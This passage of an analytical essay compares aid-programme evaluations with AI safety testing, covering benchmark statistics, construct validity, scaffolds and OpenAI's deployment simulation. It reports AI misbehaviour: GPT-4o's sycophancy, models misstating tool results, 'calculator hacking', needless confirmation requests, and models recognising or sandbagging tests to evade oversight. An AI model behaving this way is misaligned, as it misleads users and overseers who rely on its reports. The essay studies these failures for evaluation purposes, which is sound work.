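In the pilots, about 35 of every 100 such households would have been regular migrants, and 22 would have needed the loan to migrate. If the officers had spread 27 loans at random among those 57 households, about 10 would have gone to households that needed one, and migration would have risen by about 10 percentage points. If all 27 had gone to regular migrants, migration would not have risen. The measured effect of 4 points lies between the two.

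Officers had good reason to favour regular migrants. Someone already planning to leave is easy to sign up, while an officer might spend an afternoon persuading a reluctant household and still fail. Of the officers surveyed, 85 percent had a target, and most hit it almost exactly. The Economist's *More is less* reports that many apparently had a target of 450 people each. Favouring regular migrants needn't have been cynical, since they already had plans and may have asked first.

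In 2018 the lender dropped the explicit targets and told officers to look for people who needed the loan. The number of loans rose from 40,000 to nearly 90,000, and the effect partly recovered. But officers who made few loans were still unlikely to keep their jobs, and only about half of eligible households remembered getting an offer. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that, among people willing to borrow, officers put nearly twice as much effort into regular migrants as into those who needed the money. The estimate is indirect because they measured officers' effort by whether households remembered an offer.

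The researchers also tested rival explanations. Competition for too few jobs should have reduced migration in villages without loans that were surrounded by villages with them, but migration there rose slightly, if anything. Households had become richer since 2008, but changes in their measured characteristics explained only about 4 percent of the decline. Flooding is harder to rule out, because 2017 was exceptionally wet and 2008 was dry. Mistargeting doesn't obviously explain the results in the new districts either, because households there were about as likely to remember an offer.

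Evidence Action responded much better than the World Bank had. It stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018, changed the design and paid for another trial. GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's effect and took the programme off its list. In 2019, Evidence Action heard allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials. Outside investigators could not corroborate them, but the charity had already ended the partnership, and it decided that rebuilding the programme would take too much time and money. Evidence Action stressed in *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* that it was not claiming the loans didn't work. It closed the programme while researchers were still collecting data from the 2018 trial, which later showed that the effect in the original districts had partly returned.

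No Lean Season's routine monitoring would not have revealed the problem. GiveWell's *A conversation with No Lean Season, August 30, 2017* (2017) describes a plan to count loans and check for coercion and corruption, with the trial as a separate exercise. In 2018 about 41 percent of eligible households migrated with a loan, the same share as in the successful 2008 pilot. Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action said in Apolitical's *scaling what to do when the evidence disappoints* that because of testing at scale, "we were able to detect that the program wasn't working."

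### The same contract from a different employer

No Lean Season changed in size, location and management at once. A trial in Kenya tested a change in management separately by having two organisations run the same programme at the same time.

Kenyan primary schools were short of teachers, and earlier trials by non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had found that hiring extra teachers on short contracts improved learning. Contract teachers cost much less than civil servants, and schools could replace them if they did badly. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 192 state schools to three groups of 64. The government managed the hiring of a contract teacher for each school in the first group, the NGO World Vision did so in the second, and schools in the third got no extra teacher.

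After 17 months, pupils in the NGO's schools scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils in schools without a contract teacher, enough to move a child from the middle of a class of 100 up about seven places. In the government's schools, the gain was about 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

These figures are adjusted for starting scores, which happened to be higher in the government's schools, though not significantly. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 for the NGO and 0.12 for the government, and the difference is not significant. The adjustment is reasonable, and the researchers checked that nobody had tampered with the random assignment, but the contrast between the two employers is less certain than the adjusted figures suggest.

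Hiring, placement and teachers' qualifications don't explain the gap between the two versions. The government hired a teacher in 88 percent of its schools and the NGO in 86 percent, and they placed teachers in the right classes about equally often. But the government paid its teachers an average of three months late, compared with two for the NGO, and a smaller share of its schools got a monitoring visit. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* reports that 63 percent of the government's contract teachers were in school, compared with 73 percent of the NGO's, though Bold and colleagues note that this difference could be due to chance.

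Politics probably mattered more. Four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 percent of those working for the government believed the union represented their interests, compared with 15 percent of those working for the NGO. If they expected a permanent job however they performed, the short contract gave them little reason to work harder. The gap between the two employers was about half as large where teachers had little contact with the union or the national programme. Teachers weren't randomly assigned to that contact, so this evidence is only suggestive.

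### Copying the form without the function

When the government hired the 18,000 teachers, the pilot meant to inform the national programme's design had barely begun. The national version kept the short contracts but made them non-renewable, so teachers could not earn a new contract by performing well. It also dropped the training for school committees, which include parents, on how to supervise the teachers. In the trial, the government's best results, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations, came from schools with that training, high pay and central hiring. The version most like the national programme had the same pay and hiring but no training. Its schools did worse than schools with no contract teacher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Each of these versions had only four schools, so the exact figures are unreliable.

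The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for reforms that copy how an effective institution looks without copying what makes it effective. The term is an analogy with harmless animals that resemble dangerous ones. A government can pass a model procurement law or open an anti-corruption office and win approval and funding for it, even if officials still award contracts to their friends. The approval can make matters worse because it relieves the pressure to change anything else.

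AI companies could do the same with safety testing. A developer might copy a competitor's framework, testing team and long system card without giving anyone on the team the power to delay a launch. Outsiders can easily check whether the documents exist, but the framework may never have stopped anything. To find out whether it has, an evaluator would look at what happened when a test result was inconvenient, for example whether the developer postponed a launch or gave up a feature that customers wanted.

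### Which AI link each failure corresponds to

Most of the failures in the three programmes have a plausible equivalent in AI testing. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| What went wrong in the aid programme | Link in the AI chain | A possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Village workers weighed children correctly but misread the charts | Test to finding | Testers run a benchmark properly but draw the wrong conclusion from the score |
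| Officials expanded the programme before the results were in | Finding to decision | The company announces a launch date before testing starts |
| Advisers spoke to mothers when other relatives made the decisions | Finding to decision | The report goes to a safety team that has no say over the launch |
| Teachers expected to keep their jobs however they performed | Finding to decision | A developer expects the regulator to approve its model whatever the test finds |
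| Extra food replaced an ordinary meal | Decision to remedy | The developer adds an automatic filter and dismisses the people who used to review suspicious accounts |
| Mothers learned the advice but didn't follow it | Remedy to behaviour in use | A model can explain a safety rule correctly but breaks it during a long task |
| Loans went to people who would have migrated anyway | Behaviour in use to human action | A filter mostly blocks people who would never have done any harm |
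| Pregnant women's weight gain did little for birth weight | Human action to harm | Fraudsters send fewer messages, but only to people who would have ignored them |

The national improvement in nutrition has an equivalent too, since harm from AI could fall for reasons unrelated to testing.

The mistake with the loans would be particularly easy to repeat. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to help them write a scam. 900 are only curious, 80 are professionals who will manage without it, and 20 will commit fraud only if the chatbot helps. One filter blocks all 900 curious people and the 60 professionals who phrase their requests crudely, but misses the other 20 professionals and the 20 people who need help. It blocks 960 requests and prevents no fraud. Another filter blocks only the 20 people who need help. It prevents 20 frauds, but looks almost useless to a manager who counts blocked requests.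 As with the loans, nobody can tell from a single request which group it came from.

A company that pays testers for each weakness they report may likewise get many small variations of a known trick, because looking for a new kind of weakness takes longer and might turn up nothing. Bryan and colleagues recommend measuring the outcomes a programme is meant to change instead of how many loans it makes. That is good advice for AI but hard to follow, because the outcome is damage that didn't happen. It would be more practical for a developer to investigate a sample of a few hundred blocked accounts in detail and estimate how many belonged to people who both intended to cause damage and needed help to do it.

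The Kenyan trial also suggests how compulsory testing could go wrong. A government could require the same test that developers had run voluntarily, and developers could submit their reports on time but treat them as paperwork. The trial doesn't show that compulsory testing must fail, though, since some of the government-run versions did well. Bold and colleagues also cite deworming campaigns, which began with a trial and which governments successfully expanded. To learn which version of a test works, a regulator could try several and wait for the results before making one compulsory.

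### Where the comparison fails

AI safeguards have to work against people who want them to fail, a problem No Lean Season did not face. Mitchell and colleagues note that its funders and the households wanted exactly the same thing, and the programme still missed the people it was for. The Kenyan union came closest to being an opponent in the three cases, but it fought the government openly, through the courts and a strike. Underweight children do not try to look healthy when they are weighed, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A fraudster stopped by a filter can also rephrase his request and share the wording that worked, so a safeguard may become much less effective within three months. An AI evaluator therefore needs to know how quickly an effect wears off as well as how large it was at first.

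The aid researchers also had many more units to compare. They could randomly assign 192 schools, or dozens of bank branches, and expect the groups to be roughly alike. The twelve developers whose safety frameworks Bengio and colleagues compared could not be split into two similar groups of six, because one company may have more users than several others combined. However, an evaluator could examine all twelve closely, which would have been impossible with 150,000 households. Delegation is also less of a problem for some safeguards. A filter uses the same software to check every user's request, so it doesn't rely on staff the way a lender relies on loan officers. Delegation is still a problem wherever people use their own judgement, as testers, account reviewers and managers do.

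About a third of households migrated every year, so the loan researchers could detect a sizeable change by interviewing 20 households in each of the surveyed villages. Fraud is common enough to study in a similar way, but the harms that worry AI developers most are rare or have never happened. Suppose a kind of attack would happen about once every ten years without testing, and testing halves that rate. The chance of a decade without an attack is then 61 percent with testing and 37 percent without it. If an evaluator initially thinks testing is equally likely to halve the rate or do nothing, a decade without an attack should raise her confidence that testing works only from 50 to 62 percent. For such harms, she has to rely mostly on evidence about the earlier links in the causal chain.

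Aid evaluators can also take their time. The Kenyan trial ran from June 2010 to October 2011. *Scaling Up What Works* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2013) presented a first version of the results, and the journal article appeared in 2018. A contract teacher in 2018 was still doing much the same job as one in 2010. If new models kept arriving as quickly as Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5, a 17-month trial would outlast five versions. But a developer can learn some things much faster than an aid agency. It could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users and compare the model's answers within a week, while No Lean Season's researchers had to wait a year for the next hungry season.

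## From a test result to a conclusion about the model

The first link in the causal chain goes from test to finding. For example, testers might send a model several hundred dangerous requests, get no harmful answers, and conclude that the model is safe. How well the result supports that conclusion depends on how rare the harm is and how closely the requests relate to it.

### What zero failures prove

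Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a proportion p of requests of a certain kind. If the requests are independent trials, the chance that n of them produce no harmful answer is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a model that gives no harmful answers to n test prompts has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. AdvBench, a widely cited public set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts, so for a model that passes all of them the limit is about 3/520, or 0.6 percent. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all.

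That result is informative, but weaker than "no harmful answers" suggests. Such a model could give almost 600 harmful answers per 100,000 similar requests each month and still be consistent with the test. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test set.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

A regulator can't work out from an upper bound how much more confident to be after the test than before it. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) addresses this by deriving the likelihood ratio of a clean result. Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor that may have a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the derivation by hand.

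It compares two hypotheses. An unsafe model fails at rate p, and a safer one fails at half that rate, since a 50 percent reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim. The probability of n clean answers is (1 − p)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − p/2)^n for the safer one, so a clean result favours the safer model by a factor of

[(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]^n ≈ e^(np/2)

The product np is the number of failures a tester should expect from the unsafe model. If that number is large, a test with no failures is surprising and therefore informative. If it is close to zero, the unsafe model would almost certainly have passed too. The table converts Kaur's results for 520 prompts into plain ratios and uses Bayes' rule to update the confidence of an evaluator who starts out 50 percent confident in the safer model.

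| Failure rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes all 520 | Chance that the safer model does | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the safer model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 13.7 | 93% |
| 1 in 200 | 7.4% | 27.2% | 3.7 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 77.1% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 1.03 | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 1.003 | 50.1% |

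At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the unsafe model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so passing all of them is strong evidence against that rate. At 1 in 100,000, the tester would have to run the set almost 200 times to expect one failure.

Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails, instead of one that is only twice as safe, raises the likelihood ratio, but only to 1.005 if the unsafe model's failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If its failure rate is 1 in 100, the ratio is 186.

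A single failure can also be evidence for either model. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts, one harmful answer in 520 favours the safer model by a factor of nearly 7, because the unsafe one should have produced about five. If the unsafe model fails once in 100,000 prompts, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by about a quarter of one percent. For rare harms, testers therefore learn far more from a failure than from a clean result.

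Kaur also works out how many clean answers a decision needs. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator then needs a likelihood ratio of 100, which takes 915 clean answers if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100, about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000, and about 921,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the true rates for the most serious harms, such as help with biological weapons. If they are that low, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

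The formulas above assume independent trials, but if a language model wrote a million test prompts, many would be variations on the same few ideas. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as only about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.6 percent to about 2 percent. The correction is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

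Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gave results by prompt. The share of harmful responses would have been more useful, because users receive individual responses, but Kaur points out that readers can't calculate it from the card.

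Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent.

### Why a sharper test is worth more than a larger one

Testers can look for a procedure that safe and unsafe models respond to differently, instead of adding prompts. Suppose a team of experts spends a week trying to get a dangerous laboratory protocol out of a model. In one of Kaur's illustrations, such a campaign would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 percent of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is therefore 9 times as likely if the model is safe. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers when the unsafe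 rate is 1 in 1,000.

Now suppose the experts succeed 90 percent of the time against unsafe models and 85 percent of the time against safe ones, perhaps because they count any mention of laboratory equipment as a success. A failed campaign then favours the safe model by a factor of only 1.5. Five failures together favour it by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one failure of the better campaign. The gap between the success rates against unsafe and safe models is what matters, but developers often report only how often attacks succeed, and that number is the same for both campaigns.

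These percentages are hypothetical, and real ones are hard to get. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers have to try it on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. Even that rate would be too optimistic if the model under test recognised the evaluation and behaved better during it. The success rate against safe models is even harder to measure, because testers would first need a model they knew to be safe.

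Trials are also easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second independent trial requires someone else to start from the beginning.

The campaign also tests something different from the prompt set. A model might answer 99,999 of 100,000 dangerous requests safely and still give a complete protocol every time to anyone who knows the right trick. A determined attacker's chance of success depends largely on whether such a trick exists and how hard it is to find. An expert campaign tests this directly, while a larger set of ordinary prompts mostly measures how the model responds to people who don't know the trick.

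### Whether the test measures the harm it is named after

All of this arithmetic concerns the event the testers count. A benchmark named after biological risk may count something only loosely related to it. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for the link between a score and what it is supposed to represent.

The biochemist Steph Batalis notes that many people who can't name the capital of Laos would pick Vientiane from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome. Both questions test geography, but they measure different things. Batalis (2026) also points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol can't necessarily help a user whose own experiment has failed.

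*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only for risks their makers had defined in advance, for example with fixed prompts for bypassing safeguards. Only two looked for unforeseen risks. About 68 percent tested a single exchange, although users can keep trying or build up to a dangerous request gradually.

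For 79 percent of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass rate or something similar. Such a rate counts an insult the same as instructions for making a poison. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those came with a principled reason for the boundaries between levels.

The review counts every benchmark equally, whether one research group used it once or every major developer relies on it. It also barely covers expert campaigns or developers' private tests. But it does show how indirectly a typical score measures harm. A benchmark maker turns an idea such as "toxicity" into a set of prompts, and a grader turns the model's answers into a number. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm people experience, because hardly anyone has checked the scale against real outcomes.

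The choice of grader can also change the result. In Kaur's framework, a grader that flags borderline answers as well as serious ones makes failures more common, so a clean result is more informative. This is a legitimate way to learn more from a small test only if borderline answers are a good guide to serious ones. A model could stop giving mildly rude answers and still explain how to make a poison as often as before.

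Benchmark prompts may also differ greatly from what people really ask. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 messages people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real messages. This is a problem for predicting a model's everyday behaviour, but less clearly one for predicting attacks, because the real messages came from ordinary use and no large public collection of real attacks exists for comparison.

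### The same questions in a different format

The way a test asks its questions can change the score, even when the questions are sensible. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested this by giving five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The questions came from benchmarks of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), social bias and truthfulness, with general knowledge for comparison.

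| Benchmark | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The three safety scores rose by about 5 to 20 percentage points when the answer options were removed, while the general knowledge score fell by 9. The least sycophantic model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the multiple-choice version but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one.

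A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the grading. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models behaved more safely in one format. Whatever the cause, if a developer requires 90 percent on a bias benchmark, a model's chance of passing could depend on a formatting decision that has nothing to do with how biased it is.

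Gringras tested scaffolds in a larger experiment, with 60,112 scored answers from six models. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools, check its work or split up a task. Most safety benchmarks test a model without one, although companies increasingly sell models inside such software. The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise its answer. Each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The third, known as map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points.

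Much of that drop may be an artefact of the test. The copies working on the parts usually didn't see the answer options, so they gave open-ended answers that the final copy had to convert back into multiple choice. The largest losses came on the multiple-choice benchmarks for truthfulness and bias. Few users send a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the drop is weak evidence that map-reduce makes a product dangerous.

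The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A developer who finds a scaffold harmless for one model therefore has little reason to assume it is harmless for another.

Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build most of the testing software, which could have favoured that model, but map-reduce still lowered the combined score by 5.6 points when he excluded it. A grading error can also easily be mistaken for a finding. A bug in the code that read the answers created a false gap of 48 points on one set of factual questions, and Gringras caught it only by reading the answers alongside their scores.

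### Safety scores that follow general ability

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many existing evaluations were limited as indicators of either capability or safety. Some are poor indicators of safety because they largely measure capability. Gringras notes that scores on safety benchmarks correlate strongly with scores on tests of general ability.

TruthfulQA asks factual questions, and a model that knows more will get more of them right. SafetyBench tests knowledge about safety through multiple-choice questions. A developer who trained a larger model and did no safety work could expect a better score on both.

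Suppose that among earlier models, each additional 10 points on a general exam went with 8 more points on a safety benchmark. A new model scores 20 points higher on the exam and 15 points higher on the benchmark. The developer can truthfully announce a 15-point safety improvement, but the gain in general ability alone would have predicted 16. Reporting both scores together would show that the safety work had added nothing measurable.

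Such a score can still be useful despite the correlation, because greater ability does reduce some harms. If someone asks for the right dose of a medicine, a model that knows more pharmacology is less likely to hurt them. But greater ability can also make a model more useful for deliberate misuse. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 at almost everything but might reasonably count as less safe, because GPT-2 couldn't help anyone design a weapon. If a benchmark combines both kinds of harm into one score, an improvement in the first can hide a worsening of the second.

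### What developers recommend

Developers know about many of these problems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a set of recommendations based on the company's own experience, states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. The company also uses the results to decide what to focus on in its next round of safety training.

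Anthropic also tries to separate safety from ability by defining a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, rather than what the model is capable of. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which includes tests of dangerous capabilities. The definition identifies the right thing to measure, but more capable models can still score higher on a test of tendencies simply because of their general ability, as the question about medicine doses shows.

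Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million programme of research grants, gives more detailed advice. It recommends that researchers define exactly what counts as a pass, separate mild from severe cases and test through the same kind of product that people use. It also recommends penalising needless refusals, because otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

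The guidance recommends checking automated graders against human experts and grading with a different language model from the one being tested. It also warns about tests that have become so easy that all leading models score nearly the same. Such a test is like the expert campaign that succeeds almost equally often against safe and unsafe models, and making the test longer would barely help.

Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 items for simple tests and at least 100 for complex ones with several exchanges. If a model passes every item, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3 percent for the simple tests and below 3 percent for the complex ones. Tests of this size are reasonable for studying how chatbots commonly affect their users' wellbeing, but far too small for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

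Published results often lack the numbers a reader would need for this calculation. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. Publishing those counts would take almost no effort, because the developer already has them.

### The assumptions a developer should declare

A count of failures can't capture everything a safety claim depends on. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests, justify them, and let outside experts review the justifications. They identify three main assumptions behind tests of dangerous capabilities in an existing model.

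- The testers have thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task either.
- The testers have got the model to perform as well as it can.

Suppose a developer infers that a model can't help someone make a pathogen because it failed to find planted errors in laboratory protocols. This inference works only if the model must be able to find such errors to give useful help. If it could instead help by suggesting a simpler protocol, failing the test is little evidence that it can't help.

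Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. Testers can consult experts who understand how an attacker would work, and can give themselves advantages the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. The comparison with human attackers doesn't help when a model causes harm on its own, because the model might find a route no human would think of, or deliberately do badly on the test.

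Developers also use tests of current models to decide whether it is safe to train future ones. For this, they must further assume that certain warning signs, such as the ability to write simple malicious code, always appear before the dangerous ability does, and that they test often enough to notice the signs in time. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether the signs will appear first, or how far in advance.

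Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt the development of high-risk systems if a test finds unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. The second condition is very demanding, because they also argue that nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous models. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would have to stop work on such models even after a perfect test result. People who think the risk is grave enough may welcome that, but the test would then have little influence on the decision. A regulator could instead require developers to declare their assumptions, without the automatic halt, and decide case by case how much doubt to accept.

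Outsiders may soon be better able to check developers' claims. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report their findings publicly. For example, if a developer claimed that its testers had brought out a model's full abilities, an embedded evaluator could test the same model with other prompts and tools to see whether it did better.

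## From behaviour in tests to behaviour in use

A developer can draw sound conclusions from its tests and still be surprised after release, because a model may behave differently with real users. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

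The update had generally done well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users liked it.

The A/B test used real people and still missed the problem. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI then used similar ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the test. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch. These changes should help with sycophancy, but not with problems that nobody has thought to test for.

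### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's researchers have since developed a more general method called deployment simulation, which estimates how a new model will behave in use by having it respond to real conversations with an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in five steps.

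1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
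5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because of the last step, the forecast can turn out to be wrong, and everyone can see by how much.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were misalignment, such as lying about the results of a web search. The results describe ordinary chat, because the study left out business customers, programmers who build their own products on the models, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

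### How good the forecasts were

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, were right 54 percent of the time. OpenAI uses these prompts for its system cards and launch decisions.

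The percentages stand for 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero there, so the test predicted no change. In real use, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, but a test that can't detect a rise that large has a serious defect.

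The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
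|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some misbehaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, so anyone who knew the old rates could roughly rank the new ones. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

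The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this no-change forecast, which means they committed to it publicly before seeing the results. The evidence didn't support it. They scored each forecast p against the K misbehaving replies found among N real ones, using the formula

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

where a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours but slightly worse on average. The miss on presenting untrue information as true, in the fourth row of the table, was enough by itself to tip the average.

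OpenAI argues that large changes matter most. The simulation was closer than a no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on cases picked because they changed. The better argument for simulation is that it can give warning of a change, which a no-change forecast never can. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport the results of its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2.

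The researchers filed their first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set, still without having looked at the outcomes. When they did look, they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their own method. The p-value for each comparison in the table is the probability of a result at least this favourable if simulation had no real advantage. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

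| Set of forecasts | Against challenging prompts | Against no change |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

A developer needs its forecasts before release, and the only set made before release was not significantly better than either alternative. Williams and colleagues don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Later releases will provide a better test if OpenAI doesn't change the simulation between making its forecasts and seeing the outcomes.

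### Where the errors come from

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but some rates were far off. The worst errors therefore came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what people asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came mainly from generating replies through a different software pipeline from ChatGPT's,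 a problem they say they have since fixed.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the third step can find new problems. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers concluded in retrospect that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

Even a perfect simulation would leave other weaknesses. An automated grader built on GPT-5 produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it misses half of all subtle lies, it will do so both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. The researchers used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but these graders rely on models' written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. The AI publication Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, a lead researcher on the study,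 as "deeply worried" that this reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. He was commenting on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

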